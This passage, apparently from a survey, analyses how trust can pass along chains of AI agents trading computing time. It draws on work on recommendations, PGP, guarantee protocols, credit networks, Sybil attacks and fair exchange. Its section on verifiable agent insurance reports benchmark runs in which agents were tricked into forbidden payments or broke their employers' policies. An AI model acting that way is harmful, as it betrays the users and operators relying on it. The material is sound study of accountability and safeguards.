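Christianson gives a counterexample. Carol holds the backup copy of a secret key that belongs to Bob. Bob is offline, and Carol is about to lose power for good. She can broadcast the key, so that Bob still has it, or destroy it, so that nobody else gets it. Bob's security policy determines which matters more. Bob trusts Carol to follow the policy, but Alice doesn't know what it is. Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain long number. Alice naturally concludes that the number is the key, but Bob knows that this message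 means Carol has destroyed the key.

Suppose Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol. If trust passes along this chain, Alice may believe something false because Carol said it. Bob has not failed Alice, since he has said nothing to anyone. Carol was honest with Bob, but that did not commit her to being honest with Alice. One repair Christianson considers is to name the listener in the rule, so that agent A believes X when it believes that agent B says X *to A*. A can still assume that B would tell it whatever B tells others, which is reasonable for a public announcement.

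Something similar could happen in the trade without any secret code. C promises to pay 13 "when the job is done". B knows from long experience that C counts a job as done only if it runs to the end without an error, and B can truthfully tell A that C has never broken a promise. A's machine crashes in the final hour, so C doesn't pay the 13 and A loses 10. A standard contract that all three can read would prevent this misunderstanding, but it would not prevent one that B and C had arranged between themselves.

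### What has to hold for trust to pass on

Passing trust along can cause problems even when nobody misunderstands the words. In another of Christianson's examples, Bob trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob recommends Carol, who has given him excellent service because she would like to go out with him. Bob is right to trust Carol and has been honest with Alice, but Alice still gets a worse deal.

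This complicates Leskelä's example, where B trusts C because of their shared history. The 59 promises that C kept may show only that C pays B. If C needs B's business next month and expects to meet A once, it might pay B 95% of the time and A 60% of the time, and B couldn't detect the difference from its own records. B could look for evidence of how C has treated one-off partners. B could also warn C that it will treat a breach against A as a breach against itself. If C believes the warning, it has roughly the same reason to pay A as to pay B.

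A can take over B's trust in C only if B is competent to judge C and honest with A about its verdict, C treats A as it treats B, and B's trust concerns the same matter as A's deal. Christianson quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who would trust one person with a $10 loan but not a $10,000 one, and another to look after a child but not with the house key.

Finally, B has to disclose whom it relies on. Otherwise, A may unknowingly rely on an agent it already knows to be a cheat, because B's confidence in C rests on that agent's report. Disclosure matters more when participants have different owners and aims than it did when a single designer built the whole system and decided who trusted whom. But Christianson expects these participants to be reluctant to disclose, since a list of whom an agent trusts reveals a good deal about its business.

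Christianson gets round this reluctance by noting that parties can agree on a safeguard without agreeing on, or even revealing, the danger it guards against. A bank that requires two employees with different keys to open its safe need not reveal whether it distrusts its managers or fears that robbers will take a manager's family hostage. A could likewise require every customer to bring two vouchers from unrelated developers, without asking any of them to name its sources. This rule is cruder than disclosure, since unrelated developers may still rely on the same informant, but agents are more likely to accept it.

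Alfano's *The Topology of Communities of Trust* reaches similar conditions from philosophy. In Alfano's terms, within a given field, A trusts C "vicariously" through B if A trusts B, B trusts C, and A also trusts B's judgement about who is trustworthy. Plain transitivity leaves out the third condition. The test of vicarious trust is whether A would still trust C after getting to know C directly. If not, A may begin to doubt B as well, as a manager loses confidence in an employee who passes work to a subcontractor the manager distrusts.

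Alfano argues that the first two requirements still give A a reason to trust C, though not a conclusive one. People who are good at something, such as playing the piano, tend to be better than average at judging others who do it. And it is hard to imagine someone who wishes you well recommending a person they expect to betray you. Both arguments seem weaker for agents that trade. Paying debts takes little skill, and doing it does not teach B to spot an agent that won't pay. B may also have no goodwill towards A beyond what its owner's instructions require, and C could pay B for a recommendation. Alfano thinks that even among people, few communities come close to full mutual trust, and those that do tend to have three to fifteen members.

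### Discounting along a chain

Jøsang's *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Authentication Chains* distinguishes two kinds of trust that a link in a chain can represent. The first is trust in the thing A ultimately cares about, which in Jøsang's paper is whether a cryptographic key belongs to its supposed owner, and in the trade is whether C will pay. The second is recommendation trust, which is trust that an agent's reports about others are sound. The last link is of the first kind, and every earlier link has to be recommendation trust. In a chain of three links, A therefore relies on B to judge how well another agent judges others.

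An agent can be reliable without being a good judge of whether others are reliable, and vice versa. B may pay every debt on time but believe whatever it hears, or it may assess credit shrewdly but never pay its own bills. A's past dealings with B are mostly evidence about whether B pays, but a chain of trust also depends on how well B judges other agents.

The simplest way to combine links is to multiply their probabilities. If B's recommendations are sound with probability 0.9, and an agent that B soundly recommends pays with probability 0.9, A can count on payment with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. At a price of 13, A trades only if this probability is above 0.77, so the trade goes ahead. A third link of the same quality lowers the probability to 0.73, and A refuses.

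C could offer more. A needs a probability of at least 10 divided by the price, so each extra link raises the lowest price A can accept, and C can offer at most 16.

| Links of 0.9 | Probability of payment | Lowest price A can accept | C's gain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 11.11 | 4.89 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 12.35 | 3.65 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 13.72 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 15.24 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 16.94 | no trade |

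Better links lengthen a chain far more than a higher price does. At the original price of 13, a chain can have up to two links of 0.9, five of 0.95 or 26 of 0.99.

According to *The transitivity of trust*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, people trust friends of friends less than multiplying the trust levels would imply. If you trust a friend at 0.99, and your friend trusts another person at 0.99, multiplication implies that you should trust that person at about 0.98. Trusting them less may be a bias, but it may also be sensible, because a friend's friend has no particular reason to treat you as well as they treat your friend. Multiplication doesn't account for that difference.

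In another respect multiplication is too pessimistic. It treats every unsound recommendation as if C would certainly not pay, although a worthless recommendation leaves A knowing nothing about C either way. Jøsang's system, called subjective logic, keeps the two cases apart. An opinion consists of three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. If A's opinion of B as a recommender is (b₁, d₁, u₁) and B's opinion of C is (b₂, d₂, u₂), the discounting rule gives A this opinion of C:

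- b = b₁b₂
- d = b₁d₂
- u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂

A's doubts about B add only to its uncertainty about C, not to its disbelief. This seems right, because a liar's praise of C is not evidence that C is bad.

Suppose A's opinion of B is (0.9, 0, 0.1) and B's opinion of C is (0.9, 0.1, 0). A's opinion of C is then (0.81, 0.09, 0.1). Jøsang reads opinions as imprecise probabilities, so A should put the chance of payment between 0.81, if all the uncertainty counts against C, and 0.91, if it all counts in C's favour. A can trade because the whole range is above the 0.77 it needs. Adding a second recommender as good as B to the chain changes the opinion to (0.729, 0.081, 0.19) and widens the range to between 0.73 and 0.92, so the chance of payment could now be below 0.77.

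Whether A should accept the longer chain then depends on q, the probability it assigns to C paying if the recommendations are worthless. A's estimate is 0.729 + 0.19q, which reaches 0.77 when q is about 0.22. If a careless recommender is no worse than picking a stranger at random, A can accept three links as long as at least 22% of strangers pay their debts. But a lying recommender probably chose C because C will not pay, which puts q close to zero. A can therefore include the 0.19q term when guarding against honest mistakes, but should use the plain product, 0.729, where it suspects fraud.

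Nobody has a measurement of trust to test either rule against, and A has to find the inputs for both. A can use its past dealings with B to estimate how often B pays. It will usually have much less evidence of how often B's recommendations turn out well, because it has to act on a recommendation to find out.

### When vouchers make the same mistakes

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the errors are independent, which matters most when A tries to make up for weak links by asking more than one agent. Suppose B and D each examine C for a hidden flaw that would make it default, and each misses such a flaw with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability 0.01. If B and D are copies of one model that look at the same evidence in the same way, both miss it with probability 0.1, and D's opinion adds nothing. More generally, if r is the correlation between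 their errors, both miss the flaw with probability 0.01 + 0.09r. A correlation of 0.5 makes a joint miss 5.5 times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent.

This could decide the trade. Suppose that only one in five agents of C's type is sound, that sound agents always pay and flawed ones never do, and that B and D never reject a sound one. A single favourable report raises A's estimate that C will pay from 0.2 to 0.71, which is too low for A to trade. Two independent reports raise it to 0.96. Two reports from copies leave it at 0.71, and if A mistook the copies for independent judges, it would trade and lose an average of 0.71 per trade.

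This can happen even when the agents that vouch for C are not copies of one another. Models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text, and two different agents may have read the same falsified record of C's payments. One agent may also vouch for C under two names. A therefore has to ask where each opinion came from as well as how many there are, which raises the problem of disclosure again.

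In Leskelä's example, the shared modules that let A trust B also make it more likely that whatever deceives A about C will deceive B as well. B is still useful to A if it has seen C act many times when A was not there, but it is much less useful as a second opinion on evidence A already has.

A chain of similar agents can be more reliable than the product of its links' probabilities suggests, because the agents can share errors. If two links each hold with probability 0.9, both hold with probability 0.81 when they fail independently, and with probability 0.9 when they always fail together. But if A sells to a hundred customers through chains that all pass through the same model, one flaw in that model can cost A every payment in the same week. A larger seller might reasonably prefer chains that fail slightly more often but at different times.

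### Certificate authorities and PGP

Long before AI agents, internet users had to pass trust along chains to find one another's public keys. Anyone who has Alice's public key can encrypt a message that only Alice can read, and can check her signature. An attacker who replaces her key with his own can read messages meant for her and sign messages as her. Users who have never met therefore rely on certificates, which are signed statements that a given key belongs to a given person.

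One common arrangement is a hierarchy of certificate authorities, organisations that issue these statements. Christianson describes Edwina, who wants George's key and has never met him. She trusts her local authority to supply it. That authority doesn't know the key and trusts the one above it, which doesn't know it either, but George's local authority does. For Edwina to be sure of the key, trust must be transitive both up the hierarchy and back down, since the top authority must trust George's. Because the same is true for every pair of users, all the authorities must trust one another, and every user must trust them all, including those that none of the user's contacts has ever dealt with.

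Christianson calls the result "hopelessly risky", and the product rule shows why. If each of a hundred authorities has a 0.99 probability of getting through a year without a serious failure, the probability that all of them do is 0.37. Users would more likely than not be exposed to at least one bad authority each year. They also have little basis for choosing among authorities. Herald, Clarke and Christianson point out in *A Non-Transitive Trust Model for Key Distribution* that anyone with the skills can easily set up as an authority.

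PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an encryption program by Phil Zimmermann, works without certificate authorities. Users sign the keys of people they know, and each user decides whose signatures to accept. Zimmermann called these signers introducers, and their network became known as the web of trust. He did not assume that trust was transitive, and warned in the *PGP User's Guide, Volume I* that "Trust is not necessarily transferable". His example was a truthful but gullible friend who trusts the President not to lie, and who is, in Christianson's terms, honest but not competent.

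Much as Jøsang does, the program separates a key's ownership from its owner's fitness to certify other people's keys. It works out whether the key belongs to its supposed owner, but leaves the user to judge each introducer's fitness, considering both integrity and good judgement in signing. One introducer can certify another's key, so chains of signatures are possible, but the user must have approved every introducer in the chain. The guide also tells users to sign only keys that they have verified at first hand.

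According to Herald and colleagues, it was PGP's users who assumed that trust was transitive and extended the web to chains of introducers. Recommendations then rested on second-hand evidence, and Herald and colleagues cite Jøsang on the "hidden dependencies" that resulted. By default, PGP counts signatures from two marginally trusted introducers as equal to one from a fully trusted introducer. This is sensible if both introducers checked the key. If both copied it from the same bulletin board, PGP still counts two signatures, but the user has only one, unverified source. The user can't easily discover this, because PGP treats a user's opinions of introducers as confidential and leaves them out when it exports a key. This protects the privacy that Christianson expects agents to want, but it withholds information that A would need.

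Warnings that a key or agent should no longer be trusted also spread slowly through such a web. If a thief obtains Alice's secret key, she can issue a certificate that revokes the matching public key. Because there is no central list of revoked keys, she has to get the certificate to everyone who might use her key, and their software will keep accepting the key until the certificate arrives. This delay would be worse for AI agents. If C's owner replaces its weights overnight, B may notice within a day, while an agent three links away still relies on B's old recommendation.

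Even a perfect chain of certificates would establish only who C is. According to the guide, a signature on a key is not a judgment of the owner's integrity, and a user could safely sign a sociopath's key after confirming whose it was. The identity card that Zou and colleagues propose for AI agents has the same limit. For keys, Herald and colleagues would replace transitive trust with a system in which each intermediary guarantees the next. A would then need to trust only B, and only to pay if something goes wrong.

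## Chains of guarantees

Suppose B promises to pay A the full 13 if C does not, and A puts the probability that B would keep this promise at q. In the worst case C is certain to default, so A receives 13 with probability q and nothing otherwise. A can still trade if q is at least 10/13, or 0.77. Without the guarantee, A would need the same confidence in C, an agent it doesn't know. With the guarantee, A only needs to judge B, which it does know.

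A also no longer depends on B's judgement of other agents, only on whether B pays its own debts. If B trusts C too readily, B loses the money.

### The trust* protocol

Clarke, Christianson and Xiao, in *Trust*, turned such guarantees into a protocol that also works when several agents stand between A and C. They call the relationship it creates trust*, to distinguish it from ordinary trust. Their worked example is email that arrives with a guarantee of not being spam, but the same nine messages would serve for the trade in computing time:

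1. C asks B for a guarantee towards A. C offers a commission, which is the price of the guarantee, and a forfeit, which it will owe B if it fails to pay A.
2. B asks A to accept C as a customer and states its own terms, including the forfeit that B will owe A if C fails to pay.
3. A agrees and sends B a token, a cryptographically protected code that identifies this one deal.
4. B passes the token to C.
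5. C orders the computing time directly from A and attaches the token.
6. After the payment date, A tells B whether C has paid.
7. B thanks A or pays it the forfeit.
8. B passes A's report on to C.
9. C thanks B or pays it the forfeit.

B has to pay A in step 7 whether or not C pays B in step 9. The two forfeits are separate debts and may differ in size. A therefore bears only the risk that B won't pay, and B bears the risk that C won't.

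This rule lets the scheme extend over any number of links. Suppose B has never dealt with C but trusts D, which has. D guarantees C to B, and B then guarantees C to A. If C defaults, B pays one forfeit to A and collects another from D. A's contract with B does not change, and A need not know that D exists. Each further agent adds one contract between neighbours and leaves the others unchanged. When A relied on recommendations, a third link of 0.9 lowered its estimate of payment to 0.73 and ended the trade. With guarantees, the estimate stays at or above the 0.9 that A assigns to B for a chain of any length, provided B can afford to pay A even if D fails to pay B.

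Each guarantor still carries some of the risk and charges a commission for it. If B estimates C's reliability at 0.95 and assumes it will never collect anything from C, it expects to pay out 0.65 on a guarantee of 13. A estimates C's reliability at only 0.7, so it would refuse the trade without a guarantee but gains 3 with one. Any commission between 0.65 and 3 would leave both A and B better off. A guarantor can also set C's forfeit higher than its own, which gives it some reason to want a default because it would profit from one.

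Since A deals only with B, it doesn't need to know who C is or whom B relies on. This avoids the disclosure problem, because nobody has to publish a list of the agents it trusts. Neighbours can also settle in whatever form suits them. C might owe B storage space while B owes A money, which makes B a broker between the two resources as well as a guarantor.

Clarke, Christianson and Xiao, in *Extending Trust in Peer-to-Peer Networks*, applied the protocol to file sharing and ran a small simulation. A user wanted files from a provider and could reach it through any of five guarantors. When the provider was very likely to send corrupt files, all five had refused to guarantee it after 42 rounds. When the provider never sent corrupt files, the first guarantor kept guaranteeing it. This is roughly the desired behaviour, but the simulated guarantors were bound to drop a provider that kept costing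 them money, so the result is little evidence of how real guarantors would behave.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-link chain of guarantees for AI agents. An underwriter prices the risk that an agent will mishandle a job, charges the user a premium, and reimburses the user if a listed failure occurs. The underwriter can require the agent's provider to post collateral first. The arrangement resembles a performance bond in construction, where a surety company pays if the builder doesn't finish. The proposal standardises the steps of the transaction but leaves the pricing of risk to each underwriter.

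### How much a chain can carry

The protocol relies on B to pay the forfeit, but no court will make it do so, so B's guarantee itself needs backing. *Trust and Social Collateral* (Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, 2009) finds this backing in the relationship between B and A, which it calls social collateral. If B doesn't pay, A stops dealing with it, and B loses the value of their future dealings. B will therefore pay any amount up to that value.

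In one account, a Norwegian shipowner's ship was in an Amsterdam yard after repairs. The yard wanted £200,000 in cash before releasing it, and a weekend's delay would have cost the owner at least £20,000. The owner rang a banker at Hambros in London, who sent a telex asking a bank in Amsterdam to pay the yard at once. The Amsterdam bank had no connection with the shipowner, but it could lend because the owner would not want to lose the relationship with Hambros, and Hambros would not want to lose its relationship with the Amsterdam bank.

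In the model, a borrower wants an asset worth V from a lender, and there are no courts. Each link has a fixed value, which both ends lose if it breaks. The borrower first proposes a list of payments that agents will make to one another if the borrower keeps the asset. If everyone on the list accepts, the loan goes ahead. The borrower then returns the asset or keeps it. If the borrower keeps it, each agent on the list either pays its neighbour in full or loses that link. An agent will pay only if the payment is no larger than the value of the link, which gives these limits in three small networks:

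| Network | Values of the links | Largest loan |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower and lender only | 2 | 2 |
| The same, with a common friend | direct link 2; through the friend 3, then 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| No direct link, two common friends | 3, then 4; 2, then 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

In the second network, the borrower would pay the friend up to 3 to keep the friendship, and the friend would pass up to 4 on to the lender, so at most 3 can reach the lender from the borrower. A chain can guarantee only as much as its weakest link, and the amounts guaranteed by separate chains add up.

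Now suppose that C's link with B is worth 15 and B's link with A is worth 9. The chain carries only 9, too little for a debt of 13. If C defaulted, B and C could keep the 13 between them and lose B's link with A, which would leave them 4 better off. A second chain, through D and worth 5, raises the total to 14. B, C and D would now lose 14 together to gain 13, so they do better if C pays.

The single chain is still somewhat useful. With 9 of its loss covered, A needs only a one-in-four chance that C will pay, by the earlier formula (10 − g)/(13 − g). Guarantees totaling 10 would protect A from any loss, but C and its guarantors could still gain 3 together by defaulting, so removing that incentive as well would take a total of 13.

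A link that never reaches A shouldn't count. Suppose C has a cousin, an agent linked only to C, whose goodwill is worth 14. C could promise to pay the cousin 14 if C defaults on A, which seems to give C a strong reason to pay A. But C and the cousin can privately agree to keep A's money and forget the penalty, and A has no leverage over either of them. Karlan and colleagues therefore count only arrangements that leave no group of agents with a profitable side deal of this kind.

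For these arrangements, they prove that a loan is possible exactly when V is no larger than the maximum flow from borrower to lender. This maximum flow, the trust capacity between the two agents, is the most that could pass through the network if each link were a pipe with a capacity equal to its value. A link shared by several chains counts only once, so two chains that both reach A through a link worth 9 can carry no more than 9 in total.

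One half of the proof uses the flow as the list of promised payments. Every agent in the middle passes on what it receives, and no payment exceeds the value of its link. The other half relies on a 1956 theorem by Ford and Fulkerson. It concerns the ways to divide the agents into two groups, with the borrower in one and the lender in the other. The smallest total value of the links between two such groups equals the maximum flow. If V is larger than this total, the agents on the borrower's side can jointly keep the asset and lose less than V in broken links.

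B may also value its link with A at 9 but have only 6 to pay with. Karlan and colleagues handle this by splitting an agent into two halves, joined by a connection whose capacity equals the agent's budget. Incoming links go to one half and outgoing links leave from the other. In the third network of the table, a borrower able to pay only 3.5 can borrow 3.5 instead of 4. In the trade, B's chain would carry only 6, so A and C would again fall short of 13.

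An agent with a limited number of links can spread them widely or keep them within a tight cluster. If it has four chains worth 1 each, and each leads to a different lender, it can borrow 1 from each of the four. If its partners are also linked to one another, the four chains may instead lead to two lenders, and it can borrow 2 from each. Karlan and colleagues show that the dense arrangement works better when the valuable deals are large, and the loose one when they are small. Agents that mostly swap data or minor favours would therefore do better to spread their links widely, while those that lend one another expensive computing time would do better in tight clusters.

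### Borrowing in two Peruvian shantytowns

Karlan and colleagues tested the theory with a 2005 survey of 299 households in two poor communities on the northern edge of Lima. Household heads and their spouses each named up to ten people in the community they spent the most time with, and said which of them had lent them money in the past year. The survey recorded 254 informal loans, which averaged 76 soles (about $23). The average household earned around 900 soles a month. Almost half of the households had borrowed this way.

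Nobody can directly observe the value of a friendship, so the study used time spent together as a stand-in and sorted the links into weak, medium and strong thirds. For each borrower and possible lender, it counted the direct link and every chain through one common friend, grading each chain by its weaker link. It then analysed which friends people borrowed from, rather than how much they borrowed. This separates trust from need, since a person who needs no money borrows little however much others trust them.

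An additional strong path to a friend multiplied the chance of borrowing from that friend by 2.7, and an additional medium path multiplied it by 1.44. Weak paths had no clear effect. In about 42% of loans, the borrower's direct and indirect connections to the lender were both stronger than the borrower's average, compared with 14.5% where both were weaker.

The theory also predicts that a path through a friend should count as much as a direct link of the same strength, and that only the weaker of the path's two links should matter. The data are consistent with both predictions but don't test them well. Strong indirect paths seemed to count for less than strong direct links, but the difference could be chance. Adding a separate term for paths with unequal links made almost no difference, as the theory requires, but the margins of error are wide enough that the average of the two links could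 matter instead of the weaker one. People may also have spent more time together because one had lent the other money. The survey is good evidence that friends in common help people to borrow, and weaker evidence for the exact formula. It also covers only small loans among neighbours who lived, on average, about 40 metres from their friends, so its results may not apply to software agents that can change their names.

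### When a recommendation is worth believing

B might be unwilling to guarantee C's debt but happy to recommend C. A can use the same model to decide when to believe the recommendation. Karlan and colleagues apply it to hiring, where an employer cannot see whether a candidate is good but the candidate's friends can. A candidate known to be good earns a premium over the ordinary wage equal to α(S_H − S), where S_H is what a good worker produces, S is what an average recruit produces, and α is the worker's share of the difference. A poor candidate would pay friends anything up to this premium for a false reference. References are therefore credible only if the trust capacity between the recommenders and the employer is at least as large as the premium.

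This might explain why people so often find the best-paid jobs through contacts. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's sample from the 1970s, which Karlan and colleagues cite, people found fewer than half of the jobs paying under $10,000 a year through contacts, but more than three-quarters of those paying over $25,000.

In the trade, an agent that could not pay would still get computing time worth 16 if A believed B's recommendation, so it could offer B almost 16 to recommend it. A should therefore believe B only if B would lose at least 16 when A found out. A guarantee of the debt works with a less valuable link, because B will pay the 13 as long as the link is worth more than that. If A and B's link were worth 15, A could accept B's guarantee but would have no good reason to accept its recommendation alone.

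### Using the same links again and again

A link that backs one deal is not fully available for the next. *Liquidity in Credit Networks* (Dandekar, Goel and colleagues, 2010) studies what happens when agents keep trading over the same links. In its model, each agent issues its own IOUs, and each link limits how many of a neighbour's IOUs an agent will hold. The cryptocurrency systems Ripple and Stellar use similar limits, called trust lines. *Blockchain Networks* (2021) compares them to hawala, an old system merchants used to send money between countries.

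Suppose A will hold up to 9 of B's IOUs and B up to 15 of C's. C buys a small job from A for 5. C gives B an IOU for 5, and B gives A one for 5, so A never holds a claim on C. A will now accept only 4 more of B's IOUs, and B only 10 more of C's. A can spend the 5 with B, which has to accept its own IOUs back, and B can do the same with C. C could not buy a second job for 5 from A until A had bought something from B or C.

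To see how often this happens in the long run, Dandekar and colleagues repeatedly pick two agents at random and let one try to pay the other a single unit. Suppose each link has total credit c across both directions. If each pair is equally likely to trade in either direction and the network has no loops, each link spends equal time in each of its c + 1 possible states, one of which leaves no credit in the direction of the payment. A payment over l links therefore succeeds with probability (c/(c + 1))^l. With c = 10, that is 0.91 for one link, 0.62 for five and 0.15 for twenty.

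They compare each network with a central currency, in which everyone accepts a bank's money without limit and the bank has handed out the same total amount of credit. A payment then fails only if the payer has run out. For 100 agents and 10 units of credit on each link, the failure rates are roughly these:

| Shape of the network | Credit network | Central currency |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 82% | 9% |
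| Cycle | 80% | 9% |
| Star, with one agent linked to all the others | 17% | 9% |
| Complete, with every pair linked | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The first three rows follow from the paper's formulas. For the complete network, the figure is 2/(nc), where n is the number of agents. This approximation matches the paper's simulations of random networks. On a line or a cycle, the chance of success is about 2c/n, so it shrinks towards zero as the network grows. (For lines the paper gives c/n², which conflicts with its own formula for a single chain.) In a star, the failure rate depends on the credit per link and hardly at all on the number of agents.

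A long chain of guarantees is thus possible in theory but unreliable in regular use. The star network works well with few links, but every payment passes through one agent, which nearly restores the central party. The complete network requires 4,950 links to avoid both a centre and long chains, and agents with so many direct links would hardly need intermediaries.

Random networks are a more practical compromise. In simulations of 200 agents with 1 unit of credit per link, more than 90% of payments succeeded when agents had an average of 25 neighbours. With 10 neighbours each, a little over three-quarters succeeded, and adding more agents made almost no difference. A large population can therefore do without a centre if each agent keeps a few dozen links.

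These results depend on trade balancing out. If C only ever buys from A, each purchase uses up more of the credit between them and nothing restores it. Dandekar and colleagues also assume that agents make no choices and pass payments on for free. They think allowing for fees would require an entirely new kind of analysis.

Limits on single links don't stop an agent from borrowing too much in total. If ten neighbours would each accept 9 of B's IOUs, B can owe 90, and each neighbour may be unaware of the others. Ramseyer, Goel and Mazières (2019), in *Liquidity in Credit Networks with Constrained Agents*, add a cap on the total that each agent, or each group of agents, can owe. A group cap is useful where one company runs many agents that would probably default together. If the caps are tight enough, the network behaves like a star in which every pair of agents can pay each other reliably,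 whatever the pattern of links underneath. Somebody has to enforce the caps. For payment networks that use deposits in place of trust, Ramseyer and colleagues envisage one large smart contract shared by all the agents, which would again be a small central verifier, though it would only have to add up debts.

### Losses to false identities

In a Sybil attack, an attacker could invent a thousand agents that vouch for one another. This can do a lot of damage where agents count recommendations. In a credit network, the false agents can grant one another as much credit as they like, but they can take something from an honest agent only over a link on which an honest agent has extended them credit. If B has accepted a limit of 9 from one of them and no other honest agent has accepted any, the attacker can take at most 9, however many false agents it creates.

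The loss also falls on the agent that misjudged the attacker. Suppose the attacker buys computing time from A using B's credit. A ends up with B's IOU, which B has to honour, and B is left with a worthless IOU from the attacker. With a guarantee, B likewise pays A and then fails to collect from the attacker. A loses only if the fraud is large enough to bankrupt B.

This protection depends on honest agents being careful about whom they give credit to. An attacker that persuades fifty of them to give it 9 in credit each can take 450. It might first build up a good record on small deals, perhaps by trading with its own false identities, until its neighbours raise their limits. Dandekar and colleagues cite a result by Resnick and Sami that rules for adjusting the limits can, on average, reduce the total credit in the network if they resist this manipulation. Such rules make honest agents safer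 but can leave them with fewer deals.

### What guarantees cannot cover

Guarantees can secure a deal only if the relationships behind them are worth more than the deal. Like a good record, they therefore fail when the stakes outweigh all future dealings or when an agent's owner is about to retire it.

Karlan and colleagues take the values of links as given, but A would have to estimate them. How much B would lose if A broke off depends on how easily B could replace A, which B knows better than A does. A must also be willing to break off. People are more willing to do so because they get angry and because a broken promise suggests that a friend no longer cares. A's owner might prefer to forgive B and keep making money from the link, and if B expects that, the link has little value as collateral.

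The model also covers only one loan at a time. If B backs five debts of 9 with the same link worth 9, and all five fall due together, B would rather lose the link than pay 45. A would need some way to track how much B has already backed with the link, as a credit network does. Link values can also fall together. Karlan and colleagues mention later work by two of them in which part of a link's value comes from future deals. When some agents withdraw their trust, fewer deals remain possible, so other links lose value and more agents withdraw their trust.

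Finally, someone has to establish that C defaulted. In the model, every agent sees whether the borrower returned the asset. But step 6 of the trust* protocol relies only on A's claim, and Clarke and colleagues intend the protocol for settings that have no arbiter. If A makes false claims, B will charge more or stop offering guarantees. C can protect itself by finding another agent that trusts A and will refund the forfeit if A claims it unfairly. Both remedies work better against an agent that lies often than against one that lies once, about a large debt.

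A missing payment of 13 is easy to prove if the payment would have appeared on a public ledger, but other promises are harder to check. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the company running an AI agent deposits money behind a list of promises about what the agent will do. The system keeps tamper-evident records of the agent's actions. If a user complains, a verifier checks the records against the promise, and the deposit pays out if the agent broke it. The system covers only rules that a program can check, such as a ban on payments above a certain size.

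In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. It caught more than 90% of the attacks in which someone tricked the agent into a specific forbidden act, such as sending money to the attacker. It caught fewer than 20% of the runs in which a customer-service agent broke its employer's policies, often because the evidence, such as a customer's consent, existed only as ordinary conversation. When the agents recorded such evidence in a structured form, the overall detection rate rose to 79.8%. The system raised false alarms in about 7% of the runs without a violation.

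False alarms can be expensive for a guarantor. Suppose C keeps 95% of its promises and A files a claim after every deal. At the better of the two detection rates, nearly two-thirds of the payouts would be for deals in which C had kept its promise. B would have to charge for these as well as for real defaults. The system also relies on an independent verifier to follow the rules and on the company to install the recording software honestly. In principle, the company could replace the verifier with a cryptographic proof that it had checked the records correctly, but the proof cannot supply evidence missing from the records.

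## Escrow through a chain of intermediaries

A guarantee compensates A after C has defaulted. Escrow is meant to prevent the default by having C deposit the 13 before A does any work. This is simple if A and C both trust B with the money. If they don't both trust any one agent, the money has to pass through several escrows, and each agent can rely only on the ones next to it.

### Why two agents cannot swap fairly on their own

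Suppose A has finished C's computation and has the results in a file, and C has 13 in electronic money. If A sends the file first, C can keep the money, and if C pays first, A can keep the file. Computer scientists call the task of avoiding both outcomes fair exchange. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, set three requirements for it. First, if both agents follow the protocol, neither gives up and both items are as described, the swap must go through. Second, an agent that follows the protocol must always finish, with either success or an abort. Third, if one agent cheats, or sends something other than what it described, no honest agent may gain or lose anything valuable.

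Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that two agents who distrust each other cannot meet these requirements without a third party. Pagnia and colleagues sketch the argument by supposing that some protocol does meet them. The protocol has to end, so one message from C must be the first to give A enough of the money to spend. C distrusts A, so it will send that message only if it already has enough of the file to use. C could therefore stop just before sending it, with a usable file, while A still could not spend the money. Adding more rounds only changes when C can do this.

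Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that when participants may be malicious, fair exchange needs an identified process that all of them can trust from the start, even if every message arrives within a known time.

Protocols without a third party therefore offer weaker guarantees. Splitting a trade into small lots, as Schelling recommended, limits the loss to one lot. Two agents can also release secret keys to each other bit by bit. If one stops with 30 bits left to release, each can still find the rest by trying about a billion possibilities. This is fair only if both have similar computing power, which is a doubtful assumption when one is buying computing time from the other. Other protocols reduce the chance of an unfair outcome to about 1 in n by using n rounds, but they work only for special kinds of item or when message delays are limited.

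### A third party that acts only in a dispute

The simplest solution is a trustee, T, that collects, checks and forwards both items, but T then has to take part in every exchange. Optimistic protocols involve T only when something goes wrong. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, presents one for items that consist of a digital signature, such as an electronic cheque or airline ticket. If A has a signed voucher for computing time and C has a signed cheque for 13, the exchange goes as follows.

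1. Each agent sends the other enough information to check that a certain secret number would complete its signature, but not the number itself.
2. A encrypts its secret so that only T can read it, and sends it to C with a proof that the encryption contains the right number.
3. C does the same for A.
4. A sends its secret openly, which gives C the voucher.
5. C sends its secret openly, which gives A the cheque.

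The proof in steps 2 and 3 consists of repeated challenges. In each round, A encrypts a random number. C then tosses a coin and asks A either to show how it made the encryption or to hand over the encryption along with the sum of the random number and the secret. If A is cheating, it can prepare for only one of these requests, so its chance of passing 40 rounds is about one in a trillion.

If step 3 fails, A asks T to abort, and T then refuses to decrypt anything for either side. If A stops before step 4, C sends T its own secret and A's encrypted one. T stores C's secret for A and decrypts A's for C. If C stops before step 5, A asks T to decrypt what C sent in step 3. T records the first request it receives and treats later ones accordingly, so one agent cannot abort an exchange that the other has already completed.

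Earlier optimistic protocols relied on time limits. A long limit could leave one agent waiting for hours, and a short one could expose the other to fraud. Here either agent can end the exchange at any moment by contacting T, and nobody needs a synchronised clock.

This arrangement reduces T's workload, but A and C still have to trust T. If T colluded with C, it could decrypt the voucher for C and give A nothing. T also needs some power over the items. Pagnia and colleagues distinguish items that a trustee can produce when a party withholds them, such as the encrypted signatures, from items that it can revoke after delivery, such as some card payments. If T can do neither, an honest agent that has lost its item has only evidence to take to court. T could replace a missing voucher, but it could not supply the computing time that the voucher covers or take back time that C had already used.

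### Escrows that only their neighbours trust

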